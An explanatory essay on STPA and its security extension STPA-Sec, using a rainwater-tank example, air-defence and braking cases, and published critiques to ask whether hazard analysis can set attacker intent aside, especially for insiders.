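# STPA-Sec and intentional threats: hazard analysis for attackers outside and inside a system

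## Hazard analysis as control, and what makes a threat intentional

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, which engineers use to work out how systems such as aircraft, chemical plants and medical devices could cause harm before they do. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, based STPA on her theory of accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). STAMP treats an accident as a loss of control, in which somebody or something should have kept the system's behaviour within limits and did not. An extension called STPA-Sec applies the same analysis to deliberate attacks. Its guiding idea is that the source of a disruption matters less than the weakness it exploits, so engineers can remove a weakness without knowing whether a storm or a saboteur would have exploited it.

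The idea has obvious appeal when the attacker comes from outside. Its implications are less clear when the attacker is already an authorised part of the system, such as an employee or an AI program that runs part of the plant. Those implications depend on details of the method, beginning with what it replaced.

### Accidents in which nothing broke

Older methods of hazard analysis treat an accident as a chain of events, each causing the next. For example, moisture gets into a pressurised steel vessel, the steel corrodes, the weakened metal gives way at working pressure, and fragments injure people nearby. The engineer prevents the accident by breaking the chain, perhaps with thicker steel or a barrier between the vessel and the people. In fault tree analysis, a widely used technique of this kind, the analyst estimates how likely each component is to fail and combines the estimates into a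 figure for the whole chain.

That arithmetic is valid only under certain conditions. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) lists them: the components operate independently, they behave the same alone as they do in the whole, no feedback loops connect them, and the analyst can examine their interactions two at a time. Failures must also be statistically random, or there is no probability to estimate. Electromechanical equipment came close enough to meeting these conditions. Software does not, because a program with a wrong requirement does the wrong thing every time that requirement applies, and people do not either.

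The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows that an accident can happen even when sensors behave normally and software meets its requirements. According to Leveson and Thomas, software controlled the spacecraft's descent engines and had to shut them off as soon as very sensitive sensors on the legs signalled contact with the ground. Unfolding the legs normally triggered these sensors too, but the software's requirements did not mention this. The programmers had decided to start this software early to even out the load on the processor, so it took the signals for a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

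Their car ferry example comes from Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off, as every parked car does on a ferry. When the boats came in, drivers could not move the rental cars, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. No part of any car had failed. A precaution against theft had caused the trouble, which suggests that safety and security are not entirely separate problems.

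Leveson responded by asking which limit on the system's behaviour nobody enforced, rather than which part failed. For example, aircraft must keep a minimum distance from one another, and the pressure in a deep well must stay below a certain value. A pilot, a program, an interlock, a maintenance schedule or a regulator may enforce such limits. Broken parts still count as causes, since a broken valve is one way to lose control of a pressure, so Leveson and Thomas describe the chain of failures as a subset of their own model. STAMP also counts flawed requirements, misleading instruments and conflicting orders as causes, on the same footing as broken parts.

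### Losses, hazards and the worst case

STPA applies the theory in four steps. The analyst defines the purpose of the analysis, draws the system as a set of control loops, looks for control actions that would be unsafe, and then asks what could cause them. Much of the analysis depends on the definitions in the first step.

A loss is any outcome that the system's stakeholders will not accept. Death and injury are the usual examples, but Leveson and Thomas also list a failed mission, a damaged reputation and a leak of sensitive information. The description of a loss leaves out its cause, so an analyst would write "passengers die" rather than "passengers die through pilot error".

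A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss when conditions in the environment are at their worst. Engineers at a nuclear power plant cannot control the wind or move the nearby city, but they can control whether radioactive material gets out, so the release is the hazard. The analysis then assumes that the wind is blowing towards the city. A hazard also has to be a state the designers never want to occur. Being in flight can lead to the loss of an aircraft, but it is not a hazard, because preventing it would mean not building aircraft.

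The definitions of a hazard and of an unsafe control action therefore both include the worst case, without mentioning an attacker. Leveson and Thomas apply this assumption throughout. They do not let the analyst dismiss a danger because a safeguard exists, since in the worst case the safeguard does not work. They also do not ask how likely the danger is, because nobody knows the likelihood before there is a detailed design, and for systems full of software nobody knows it afterwards either.

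This worst-case assumption matters for deliberate harm because an analyst who has assumed the worst weather at the worst moment, with bystanders in the worst place, has already assumed much of what an outside attacker would try to arrange. But the assumption is about the environment, and the analyst decides where the environment begins. Leveson and Thomas describe a system as an abstraction that the analyst conceives, and they advise drawing its boundary around the parts over which the designers have some control.

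### A water tank in four steps

Suppose a building collects rainwater from its roof in a tank in the attic. Water flows in whenever it rains. A gauge measures the water level. A small computer, the controller, reads the gauge and sets a valve in the drain pipe at the bottom of the tank, anywhere from shut to fully open. A caretaker sets the level at which the controller starts draining the tank. The building's electrical switchgear is in the room below.

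In the first step, the losses are damage to the switchgear and injury to anyone in the room. The hazard is that water comes over the rim of the tank. An overflow might do no harm if the room is empty and the power is off, but the analysis assumes conditions in which it does. "The gauge breaks" is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard, and Leveson and Thomas warn that beginners often confuse the two. Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that the system has to enforce: the water must stay below the rim. This step deliberately leaves open how the system should do this, so that nobody settles on the first solution that comes to mind.

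In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a hierarchy of controllers and the processes they act on, with commands passing down and feedback passing up.

```
              CARETAKER
   draining  |         ^  level shown
   level     v         |  on a display
              CONTROLLER
   valve     |         ^  gauge
   setting   v         |  reading
         TANK AND DRAIN VALVE   <---  rain
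```

Height in the drawing stands for authority. The controller controls the tank and is itself the process that the caretaker controls. The rain is a disturbance, an input that no controller in the drawing controls. The arrows show only which commands and reports can travel. Leveson and Thomas write, "A control structure does not assume obedience." Later steps consider whether the valve moves when commanded and whether the caretaker looks at the display.

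Each controller also has a process model, which is its picture of the thing it controls. For the computer, this is a few stored values, such as the current level and the last valve setting. For the caretaker, it is a set of beliefs, perhaps that the tank looks after itself in a storm. Accidents often start when the process model doesn't match the thing being controlled. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down so softly in a crosswind that the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not detect the landing, so the thrust reversers, which use engine power for braking, would not deploy. The pilots assumed the reversers would deploy as usual and called for high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment.

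The third step is to identify when each control action would lead to the hazard. A control action can go wrong in four ways, a list that Leveson and Thomas call provably complete. The tank's controller has one action to examine, opening the drain, which can lead to an overflow in all four ways.

| Type of unsafe control action | The tank's controller |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Leaves the drain shut while rain is falling and the water stands close to the rim |
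| Given, and unsafe | Opens the drain by a crack while far more water is coming in than a crack lets out |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | Opens the drain fully, but so late that the tank overflows before the drain catches up |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | Shuts the drain again while the water is still high and the rain continues |

Every entry must name a context, because nobody would have built in an action that was unsafe in all circumstances. Opening the drain slightly, for example, is good practice in a drizzle. The context must be the true state of the tank. The controller's stored information about the tank comes later, as a possible explanation. Each entry can be restated as a requirement on the controller, for instance that it must open the drain early enough for the drain to catch up.

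In the fourth step the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could occur, or how a safe one could fail to take effect. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons why a controller might act unsafely. It may have failed physically, its decision rule may be flawed, another controller may have given it an unsafe command, or its process model may not match reality.

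A tank's drain can open too late even when no part has failed. Falling water makes ripples that cause the gauge reading to fluctuate, so the programmer has the controller average the readings over several minutes. In ordinary rain the average follows the water level closely, but in a cloudburst the tank fills faster than the average can rise. When the water is nearly at the rim, the average is still below the level that triggers draining. The gauge measured correctly, the averaging worked as intended, and the valve moved on command. The aircraft brakes that Leveson and Thomas use as their running example have the same weakness, because filtering the wheel-speed signal can delay the indication that the aircraft has landed, and so delay braking.

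A correct command can also fail to have its intended effect. The controller may open the drain in time, but the street sewer it empties into is already full. Similarly, an aircraft may brake hard on a runway so wet that its wheels skim over the surface. Leveson and Thomas want both kinds of scenario written out in full, because a bare list of causes ("gauge fault", "slow valve") hides how things that are harmless on their own, such as the averaging and the cloudburst, can combine to cause harm.

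### Malicious or accidental, inside or outside

Nobody in these scenarios meant any harm. Now suppose the caretaker sets the draining level right at the rim because he wants as much water as possible for the garden. A storm causes an overflow that ruins the switchgear. He set the level on purpose but did not want the flood. Suppose a different caretaker chooses the same level because he wants the flood. The command, the storm and the overflow are the same in both cases.

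*Revisiting the Relationship Between Safety and Security* (Karanikas, 2018) distinguishes security events from safety events by whether someone intended the outcome. Karanikas argues that intending the action does not work as a test, because many safety events began with a deliberate act that looked wrong only in hindsight. This gives a usable definition of "malicious", in which somebody brings about the cause in order to produce the harm. The test does not clearly classify a caretaker who sells the stored water, foresees that a tank kept so full may overflow, and carries on regardless. He does not want the flood, but he has stopped working for the purpose that his job serves.

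A second question, which people often confuse with the first, is whether the cause arises within the system or in its environment. The words "safety" and "security" blur the two questions, in ways that vary between trades. Karanikas cites the engineering company ABB, which counts unwanted interference with a system as a security problem whatever the motive, and writers for whom motive is the only difference between safety and security. In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) reviewed existing definitions to identify the distinctions behind them. They mapped the usage of three sectors (the power grid, nuclear generation, and telecommunications and data networks) onto their framework and found inconsistencies and overlaps.

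The framework's name is made from its two axes, System–Environment and Malicious–Accidental. Crossing them gives four cells, and the tank can fill every one.

| | Cause arises in the environment | Cause arises in the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Accidental** | A cloudburst brings more water than the fully open drain can carry | The controller averages its readings and opens the drain too late |
| **Malicious** | A stranger plugs the drain pipe where it leaves the building | The caretaker sets the draining level at the rim in order to flood the room |

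In Karanikas's summary of the framework, security risks are malicious and come from the environment, while safety risks are accidental and arise from the system. These are the lower left and upper right cells. He objects that this leaves out the other two cells, and gives a real example of each. The Fukushima Daiichi disaster of 2011 was an accident that began outside the plant, and two of Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards killed her in 1984. The summary may well be a fair description of what people usually mean by "security" and "safety", but the examples show that the two cells don't cover everything that can go wrong.

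His other example also belongs in the lower right cell. The co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 crashed the aircraft deliberately, and the authorities, "strangely" in the view of Karanikas, investigated the crash as a safety event. Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep hijackers out, and this also helped the co-pilot, who was entitled to be in the cockpit, to lock the captain out.

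The second axis, "system or environment", can refer to where the cause starts or to where the harm occurs. Li and Hankin (2015), in *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS*, a paper on industrial control systems, read the framework as separating safety from security by origin and by consequence. On their reading, accidents may damage the environment, while attacks may harm both the system and the environment. In the tank example, the harm occurs in the room below in all four cells, and only the starting point varies. The starting point matters to the analysis because the definition of a hazard assumes worst-case conditions only in the environment.

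It follows that a cause can move to a different cell without anything in the world changing. As Karanikas remarks, everything here depends on a precise definition of the system. If the analyst draws the boundary around the tank, the gauge, the valve and the computer, the caretaker is part of the environment, and the worst-case assumption covers whatever he does with the setting. If the boundary includes him, he becomes a controller, with responsibilities and a process model of his own. In the third step, the analyst still lists his possible wrong settings, whatever his reasons, but no longer assumes the worst of him. STPA-Sec deals with the first axis by having the analyst include malicious causes as well as accidental ones in the loss scenarios. The remaining question is how it deals with the second.

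## The case that intent can be set aside: STPA-Sec

William Young, a US Air Force officer, created STPA-Sec and published it with Leveson. Their paper *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) presented it to a conference of computer security specialists. In 2014 they argued for it to a wider readership of computing professionals in a column in *Communications of the ACM*. An earlier MIT thesis, *A systems-theoretic security model for large scale, complex systems*, had already extended STAMP to security and applied it to US air transport. Young and Leveson extended STPA, so that engineers could look for attacks with the procedure they already used for accidents.

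Young and Leveson begin by observing that safety engineers and security specialists have the same job, preventing losses, but share few methods. They accept the usual view that intent is the key difference between the two fields, but doubt that it matters much for prevention.

Part of Young and Leveson's case is that nobody may ever establish the intent. Suppose the room under the water tank floods, and investigators find the draining level set at the rim. They may never learn whether the caretaker wanted more water for the garden or wanted the flood. The engineer who redesigns the tank doesn't need to know, because an overflow pipe just below the rim, wide enough for the worst cloudburst, keeps the switchgear dry in both cases. Young and Leveson want most of the effort to go into measures like this, because designers control the design but know very little about who might attack it.

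Young and Leveson also expect vulnerabilities to be far fewer than threats. To list threats, an analyst has to guess the motives, abilities and targets of everyone who might attack, then rank the guesses, and a wrong ranking puts the defences in the wrong places. Contrary to a common assumption, Young and Leveson argue, a defence against the most sophisticated attacker won't necessarily stop lesser ones. A careless requirement or a loose operating procedure can let in an amateur whom the analyst left out of the ranking. An analyst who starts from losses has a short initial list, which for the tank is two losses and one hazard, and expands it step by step, so a reviewer can trace each later entry back to an earlier one and look for gaps. Young and Leveson concede that nobody can prove such a list complete.

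The comparison of numbers depends on what "vulnerability" means. In everyday computer security, it is a specific flaw, such as a bug in one version of a program, and there are many of these. Young and Leveson use the word for the security counterpart of a hazard, something as general as "water comes over the rim". There are few vulnerabilities in this sense partly because the analyst describes them so broadly. The analyst still has to consider specific flaws in the fourth step, when working out how the water could get there, but by then knows which loss each flaw could cause and can set aside those that cause none. So the claim holds, though it is more about organising the work better than about reducing it.

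Their last argument is that a designer who controls a vulnerability also stops attackers nobody has thought of. The overflow pipe works against a stranger who takes over the valve by computer, even if the designer has never heard of computer intrusion. Young and Leveson write in the column that controlling vulnerabilities prevents disruptions from known threats and from "unknown threats, such as insiders". They conclude that "the source of the disruption does not matter." They give no example of an insider there, so their claim about insiders rests on the general argument.

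### Strategy before tactics

Young and Leveson explain the change of approach with the military distinction between tactics and strategy. Tactics are the means to a particular end, such as guarding a network, while strategy is the art of gaining and keeping an advantage. They think security specialists do a lot of tactical work and too little strategic work.

They illustrate this with a data breach in which someone steals customers' personal details. The investigators reconstruct the thief's route past the firewall and the encryption, identify the barrier that should have stopped the thief, and recommend adding it. This follows the chain-of-events model of older hazard analysis, with the thief as the first link. The investigators are unlikely to ask why the company kept all the details in one place, because that was not an event in the chain.

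Strategic analysts begin by identifying the services that must continue and the losses that are unacceptable. A nuclear power plant, for example, has to produce power without releasing radioactivity, and both goals apply whether the threat is an accident or an attack. In their conference paper, Young and Leveson describe a team of security, operations and domain experts who focus on the structure that let the system become vulnerable rather than on the attacker. This mix of experts makes sense because a specialist in network intrusion may not know which of a plant's services matter most.

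Leveson has since given another reason not to begin at the network's edge, which is that keeping intruders out of connected systems has proved virtually impossible. Fleming, in the textbook chapter *Introduction to STPA-Sec*, adds that computer defences do not necessarily detect or counter an attack on a physical system. He thinks that working upwards from a list of threats suits ordinary information technology but falls short where computers act on the physical world. His claim is narrower than that of Young and Leveson, who want to reorder the whole field.

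"Strategy" is a slightly odd word for what Young and Leveson propose. Strategists seek an advantage over an opponent, and military strategists spend much of their time on what the enemy will do next. Young and Leveson use the word to mean attention to outcomes, and none of their steps requires the analyst to anticipate an opponent's reply. They do say that their approach adds to conventional security work, which has to continue.

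### Where the attacker enters

STPA-Sec hardly changes the STPA procedure. The first three steps are the same, and analysts consider deliberate causes only in the fourth, when they identify loss scenarios.

STPA-Sec considers the attacker this late because the earlier steps let analysts ask precise questions about him. Once an analyst knows that opening the drain late in a cloudburst floods the switchgear, the analyst can ask who could delay the opening and how. The broader question of who might attack a water tank has no useful answer. Leaving the attacker until late also means that analysts need much less intelligence about enemies to get started, and can begin when a project has goals but no hardware, while changes are still cheap. They can also catch conflicts between safety and security early. An analyst who had listed "the ferry cannot unload" among the losses would have had reason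 to examine closely an anti-theft device that stops cars from rolling.

In *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Leveson (2020) illustrates the fourth step with an aircraft's brakes. Pilots can set the brake computer before landing so that it brakes automatically after touchdown. One unsafe control action is that the computer is set but does not send the brake command. This can happen if it wrongly treats the aircraft as still in the air. The brakes may also fail to respond when the computer does send the command. Leveson first writes the accidental scenarios for both cases. To cover security, she then asks how an adversary could inject, forge, tamper with, intercept or learn the information each scenario depends on. Most of her answers have a close accidental counterpart.

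| What goes wrong | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
| The wheel speed reads too low | The wheels skim over a wet runway | An adversary forges a low reading |
| The wheel speed arrives late | Filtering delays the signal | An adversary disrupts the channel to delay it |
| The wheel speed never arrives | The sensors fail | An adversary blocks the signal or cuts the sensors' power |
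| The computer sends the brake command, but the brakes do not respond | An earlier command put the brakes into another mode | An adversary injects a command that puts them into that mode |

An analyst who had finished the safety work would already have the first two columns, so adding the third takes little extra work. This is good evidence for Young and Leveson's view that the safety and security analyses are mostly the same. The table is less encouraging about insiders, because each adversary in it interferes with a signal, a command or a power supply, while the pilots and the computer are still trying to stop the aircraft.

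Leveson includes the pilots as controllers and says that STPA can handle people in the same way as hardware and software. One of the pilots' unsafe control actions is to leave the brake computer on when the braking system is misbehaving. Her example of a cause is that the operating procedures did not tell them to switch it off after a fault warning. The method would also allow an analyst to add a pilot who leaves it on because he wants the aircraft to run off the runway. But Leveson's extra question would not lead the analyst to this pilot, because it is about corrupted or leaked information and his information is accurate.

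One item in her question, information leaking to an adversary, also has no proper accidental equivalent. A sensor can fail by itself and cause harm, but leaked information harms nobody until somebody uses it. To see why the leak matters, the analyst has to imagine a person who wants something and will take a further step to get it.

### Friendly fire

In the column, Young and Leveson use friendly fire to illustrate the equivalence of accident and attack. They write that such accidents usually happen because someone mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy.

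The example fits a control loop well. The operator of an air-defence battery decides whether to launch a missile. The operator's process model includes a belief about whether each aircraft on the screen is friendly or hostile, and feedback such as an identifying signal from the aircraft keeps that belief up to date. Launching at a friendly aircraft is an unsafe control action. The operator may mistake a friendly aircraft for a hostile one and fire because a fault cuts off the signal or because an enemy sends false signals. Both cases involve the same wrong belief and the same wrong order. They also share the constraint that the operator must never launch at a friendly aircraft, and one obvious safeguard, requiring independent confirmation before launching.

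Some other safeguards work against only one of the two causes. A lost signal leaves a gap that the operator can notice, so a rule to treat a silent aircraft as unidentified rather than hostile would prevent many accidents. The rule doesn't help when an enemy forges a signal, because the aircraft is not silent. An analyst who stopped after the accidental scenario might adopt the rule and consider the problem solved. The example therefore supports the order of work that Young and Leveson recommend, in which one analysis serves for both cases until the fourth step, when the analyst does need to think about the enemy.

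Both versions also involve an operator who is trying to do the job properly. An operator who knows that the aircraft is friendly and fires anyway issues the same order, but independent confirmation of the aircraft's identity would not stop him, because he already knows it. The designer would have to require a second person's consent to the launch, and studying friendly-fire accidents would give the designer no reason to think of that.

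### Requirements before there is a design

Later work concentrated on using STPA-Sec at the beginning of a project. Span's master's thesis, *Conceptual Systems Security Analysis Aerial Refueling Case Study* (2018), divides the method into three phases, from which engineers derive security requirements for the concept, criteria for the design and specifications for the architecture. Its example is a hypothetical aircraft that refuels others in flight. Span also presented the phases in a paper with Mailloux, Grimaila and Young, *A Systems Security Approach for Requirements Analysis of Complex Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018). Mailloux, Span and colleagues then applied STPA-Sec to a hypothetical autonomous space system in *A Top Down Approach for Eliciting Systems Security Requirements* (2019).

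Span and Mailloux (2018), in *Conceptual Systems Security Requirements Analysis*, call their study of the refuelling aircraft an independent evaluation of the method, but Young co-authored the study, so "independent" is an overstatement. Their argument for starting early is still sound. At the concept stage, analysts can choose a different design, but once the system is finished they can only add protections to it.

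In a set of slides titled *STPA-Sec Analysis for DevSecOps Reference Design*, Feighery, Reule and colleagues (2021) applied the phases to the US Department of Defense's reference design for building, testing, releasing and monitoring software in a continuous cycle, with security work throughout. In the conceptual analysis, they stated the system's purpose and listed three losses: stakeholders' trust, software that meets operational needs, and the secrecy of critical data. They linked these to five hazards, including losing control of sensitive information and passing software through the process incorrectly, and turned each hazard into a constraint.

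In the architectural analysis, Feighery and colleagues assigned responsibilities, drew the control structures and examined 67 control actions. One was security monitoring, in which staff watch the system's components and scan for weaknesses. It is hazardous if nobody does it, if it starts too late or if it stops too soon, because intrusions then go unnoticed. It is also hazardous if someone exposes or manipulates it, or if it uses up the system's computing resources. In the design analysis, they turned these hazardous conditions into constraints, for example that monitoring must run without interruption and that the system must prevent tampering with it. They also wrote a causal scenario in which an adversary learns how the monitoring works, manipulates it, gets in unnoticed and disrupts operations.

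The word "adversary" appears only in that scenario, as Young and Leveson's order of work requires, but some of the earlier entries already imply one. An analyst who writes that "unauthorized activities go undetected", or that somebody might manipulate the monitoring, is thinking about a person doing something they should not. When the losses include stolen data, it is hard to write the early steps in the neutral terms an analyst could use for an overflowing tank.

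The word "unauthorized" sorts actions by permission, which matters for insiders. Feighery and colleagues require the designers to settle which actions are authorised before they configure the monitoring. An administrator who misuses access that he legitimately holds could comply with every rule based on that distinction, so he would not appear under "unauthorized activities". A full analysis might well have found him another way, since the slides are a demonstration and list the production of "actual, meaningful requirements" as future work.

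Young also adapted STPA-Sec into a method called Functional Mission Analysis for Cyber, which the Air Force directed its new Mission Defense Teams to use as their baseline, according to *William Young*, a short biography from Sustainability Leaders Network. The directive shows that Young persuaded his own service, but not that the method finds attacks other methods miss. A formal comparison with red teams (specialists who play the attacker) was still unfinished when the column appeared.

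### A definition of safety that includes attack

In her 2020 chapter, Leveson bases the argument on definitions. She defines safety as freedom from losses, and an accident as any undesired or unplanned event that results in a loss. Neither definition mentions causes, so safety as she defines it includes protection against attack. She admits that whether safety and security overlap depends on how one defines them, and says the definitions should be judged by which lead to better solutions.

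Leveson then makes a stronger claim than the column's, that "intentionality is not very important" for analysing safety and security or for preventing losses. When a chemical plant explodes, the harm is the same whether or not somebody intended it, but the same measures would not necessarily prevent both explosions. Her claim also requires that the most effective controls be the same in both cases. She supports this with the example of Stuxnet, a worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges by making them spin too fast and that a mechanical speed limiter could have stopped. The example shows that the same controls can work best in both cases, but a single well-chosen example can't show that they generally do.

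In her own slides, *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity*, Leveson credits Young with the integrated approach and says, more carefully, that the difference in intent "usually doesn't matter in prevention". "Usually" is easier to defend than "not very important", and it leaves room to ask when intent does matter.

Blokland and Reniers, whose chapter appears in the same book as Leveson's, think that intent fundamentally changes the problem. In their account, a safety issue becomes a security issue when people's objectives conflict. Accidents repeat themselves, so safety specialists can learn from statistics. Attackers keep inventing new methods, so past data is much less useful for predicting what they will do, and the analyst needs other tools, such as game theory. The part of this objection about statistics does not apply to Leveson's method, because STPA does not rely on estimates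 of likelihood. The point about invention is harder to answer, since a list of scenarios written this year will not include methods invented next year. Her best reply would be that a new method of attack still has to get the water over the rim, which the overflow pipe is there to prevent.

Leveson also notes briefly in the chapter that security breaches can start inside the system and "wreak havoc on the environment". This corrects the habit of equating security with keeping intruders out, but she does not say how an analyst should look for such a breach. One of her example safety constraints, that nobody may detonate a bomb "without positive action by an authorized person", shows how an analyst could overlook one. It is a good rule against faulty wiring, software errors and thieves, but an authorised person who decides to set off the bomb complies with it.

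### Whether the source matters

Young and Leveson expected readers to think they wanted to ignore attackers. "We are not suggesting that intent need not be considered," they write in the column, and they call adversary action a critical consideration. Analysts will get to the threats once they understand which disruptions would lead to a critical loss. Young and Leveson also write that the source of the disruption does not matter.

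The two statements are consistent if the second describes the first three steps. An entry such as "leaves the drain shut while the water stands close to the rim" applies equally to a controller that is broken, badly programmed or under a stranger's control. The analyst can leave out the source of the behavior at that stage because nothing written so far depends on it.

The two statements conflict if the second describes the finished defences. If the source of a disruption made no difference to those defences, the analyst would have no reason to add deliberate causes in the fourth step, because they could not change the design. In the friendly-fire example they could, since a rule that deals with a lost signal fails against a forged one. Yet Young and Leveson seem to mean something close to this stronger claim. They end the column by saying that the proximate cause of a disruption does not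 really matter, and that what counts is how well the strategy controls its effects.

The stronger claim is true for some controls. The overflow pipe and the centrifuge's speed limiter both act directly on the dangerous state, whatever caused it. They are also out of the attacker's reach, since a worm in the control software cannot unbolt a mechanical limiter and a stranger on the internet cannot plug a pipe. The pipe protects the switchgear from the cloudburst and the stranger, but it may not protect it from the caretaker, who can plug it.

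"Source" therefore covers both what a person wants and what that person can reach. Young and Leveson make a good case that the analyst can set aside what the person wants for most of the work. The analyst still has to consider reach, because it determines which safeguards will be working when they are needed. The control structure shows part of that reach because it includes who may give which commands, but it would omit the caretaker's ladder, which is not a command.

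This affects how far the column's claims about insiders hold. Young and Leveson count insiders among the "unknown threats", but the caretaker is in the drawing, and the analyst has listed his responsibilities, his commands and the information he receives. Only his purpose is unknown. The designers can protect the switchgear without discovering his purpose, for instance by putting the pipe out of his reach or by having someone else inspect it. To see that they need to, however, somebody has to ask what he could do if he wanted a flood. The analyst can ask this without evidence about the real caretaker's motives, but has to assume a bad one for the sake of argument.

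Some controls depend on a person's motive. In her slides, Leveson lists law, insurance, culture and individual self-interest among the ways to enforce constraints on a system. These work by giving people reasons to behave. Fear of dismissal may well restrain a caretaker who is selling the stored water on the side, but it could not have stopped the Germanwings co-pilot, who intended to die.

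## The case that attackers must be modelled explicitly

Young and Leveson bring in the attacker at the fourth step of STPA-Sec, and several researchers who have worked with the method think it gives the analyst too little help there. They accept most of the method, including its control structures, its lists of unsafe control actions, and its premise that an attack, like an accident, does damage through a loss of control. But they doubt that anyone can usefully describe a deliberate attack without saying who is attacking, how, and why, and they have proposed several ways of building those questions into the analysis.

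### What an analyst needs to know about an attack

Schmittner, Ma and Puschner (2016) reached this view in *Limitation and Improvement of STPA-Sec for Safety and Security Co-analysis* by trying the method on the battery management system of a hybrid car. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu, Wagner and Luo, 2020) summarises their findings that STPA-Sec gives too little guidance on deliberate causes, leaves out data exchanges that play no direct part in controlling the process, and does not cover properties that matter mainly to information security, such as confidentiality.

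Schmittner and colleagues addressed the lack of guidance by adding prompts for the analyst, such as tampered feedback, an injected control algorithm and deliberate congestion of the feedback path. For the water tank, these would lead the analyst to consider an attacker who falsifies the gauge reading, replaces the program that averages the readings, or clogs the link so that readings arrive late. All of these attacks target a link or the controller's program. The caretaker sets the draining level with a command that travels normally, so these prompts would not lead the analyst to consider it.

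Altawairqi and Maarek (2019), in *Exploring the Modeling of Attack Strategies for STPA*, say a security scenario needs the attacker's intention, the attacker's capabilities and the system's attack surface, meaning the points where an attacker could reach it. An accidental scenario needs none of these. The scenario "an adversary forges the gauge reading" is incomplete without them, because the right defence depends on whether the gauge is wired inside a locked attic or reports over the building's wireless network. Intention matters because it suggests what the attacker will do if the first attempt fails. Someone who wants to ruin the switchgear may go on to plug the pipe, while someone who was just curious about the gauge probably won't.

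*A formal methodology, based on STPA and leveraging Event-B* describes a method for critical infrastructure that a University of Southampton team developed from a version published in 2017. In the 2017 version, the team expected most security problems to emerge from the causal analysis, much as Young and Leveson do. But safety dominated, and security problems with no effect on safety, such as a leak from a controller's process model, did not come up easily. This is indirect evidence about STPA-Sec, because the team was judging its own earlier method, but both methods introduce the attacker in the causal analysis.

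The complaint about confidentiality is weaker. STPA lets the analyst count a leak as a loss, and Feighery and colleagues did so in their analysis of the Defense Department's software process. Yu and colleagues still think the method misses leaks, because the control structure shows commands and feedback, and an eavesdropper disturbs neither. They tested this in *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2021) by analysing a car that the owner unlocks with a smartphone, once with STPA-Sec and once with their own method. Both analyses began from the same list of vulnerabilities, which included a leak of sensitive information. The STPA-Sec analysis then found that somebody could intercept and decrypt the phone's registration data on its way to the server. So STPA-Sec can find how data might leak once the analyst has listed leaks as a vulnerability.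 It probably helped that Yu and colleagues used a prompt in the first step to consider confidentiality, integrity (nobody has altered the data) and availability (the service works when needed).

Most of these criticisms also predate Leveson's 2020 chapter. Her question there about corrupted or leaked information provides much of the guidance that Schmittner and colleagues found lacking, but it does not cover what the adversary wants or can do.

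### Profiles of attackers

Altawairqi and Maarek supply the missing information with attack-defence trees. An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it below, each broken down into smaller steps. Some steps are alternatives, while others must all succeed. An attack-defence tree adds the countermeasures that would block particular steps.

Altawairqi and Maarek use the example of a cyber-attack on a German steel mill, which the country's Federal Office for Information Security described in an annual report without naming the plant. The attackers got into the general network with a phishing email, moved into the production network, and disabled the safety settings of the blast furnace, causing serious damage. Their analysis begins with an ordinary STPA, in which the losses are death or injury and a halt in production, the hazards include an overheated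 furnace, and the unsafe control actions include opening the hot air valve while the cooling pump is shut.

They then draw the tree in three tiers. The top tier holds the attacker's intention, here to kill people or do enormous physical damage. The middle tier lists the ways the attacker could interfere with the control loop to do this: manipulating the temperature reading, increasing the hot air or preventing cooling. The bottom tier lists the specific flaws in networks and operating systems that the attacker exploits to run malicious software on the control computer. This arrangement is useful because it traces a path from a phishing email to an overheated furnace.

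Altawairqi and Maarek also suggest attaching to each scenario a profile of the attacker's skills and methods. The profiles range from the "script kiddie", who relies on material that others have published, through two kinds of experienced hacker, to the "elite hacker", who designs new tools. The profile narrows the analysis to attacks such a person could carry out, though they add that it should not stop the analyst from considering others. The classification is a little muddled, because they say it describes ability regardless of intention but separate the two kinds of experienced hacker by purpose, one showing off and the other seeking money or political ends.

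None of the profiled attackers works at the mill. In Altawairqi and Maarek's account of the plant, an operator watches the dashboard and can order more cooling water or stop the hot air in an emergency. An operator who wanted the furnace to overheat could do nothing when the temperature rose. An analyst could add this operator to the tree under "attacker prevents cooling", but the profiles, which are supposed to focus the analyst's attention, direct it to people who come in over a network.

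### Components, errors and flows of data

Other researchers have changed the model of the system as well as the model of the attacker. In 2017, Friedberg, McLaughlin and colleagues published STPA-SafeSec, which combines STPA and STPA-Sec in a single analysis. A control structure shows that a gauge reports to a controller but not whether the report goes by cable or by radio, and attackers depend on such details. Friedberg and colleagues therefore map the abstract control structure onto the real components. Altawairqi and Maarek describe this physical layer as a model of the attack surface, in which the attacker acts on components. STPA-SafeSec adds causes related to integrity and availability, which cover a falsified or blocked signal but not eavesdropping.

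STPA-SafeSec also adds security constraints to the safety constraints, with guidance on how each security constraint might affect safety. Suppose the tank's controller locks out anyone who enters the wrong password three times. This helps against a stranger guessing passwords, but it could also lock out a flustered caretaker trying to open the drain during a cloudburst. An analyst who considers both kinds of constraint together might notice this conflict before it happens.

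In his doctoral dissertation, *A Development and Assurance Process for Medical Application Platform Apps* (2016), Sam Procter adapted STPA to software that coordinates separate medical devices, for example by stopping a painkiller pump when the patient shows signs of breathing trouble. The resulting method, SAFE (Systematic Analysis of Faults and Errors), treats dangers that reach a component from outside separately from faults that arise within it.

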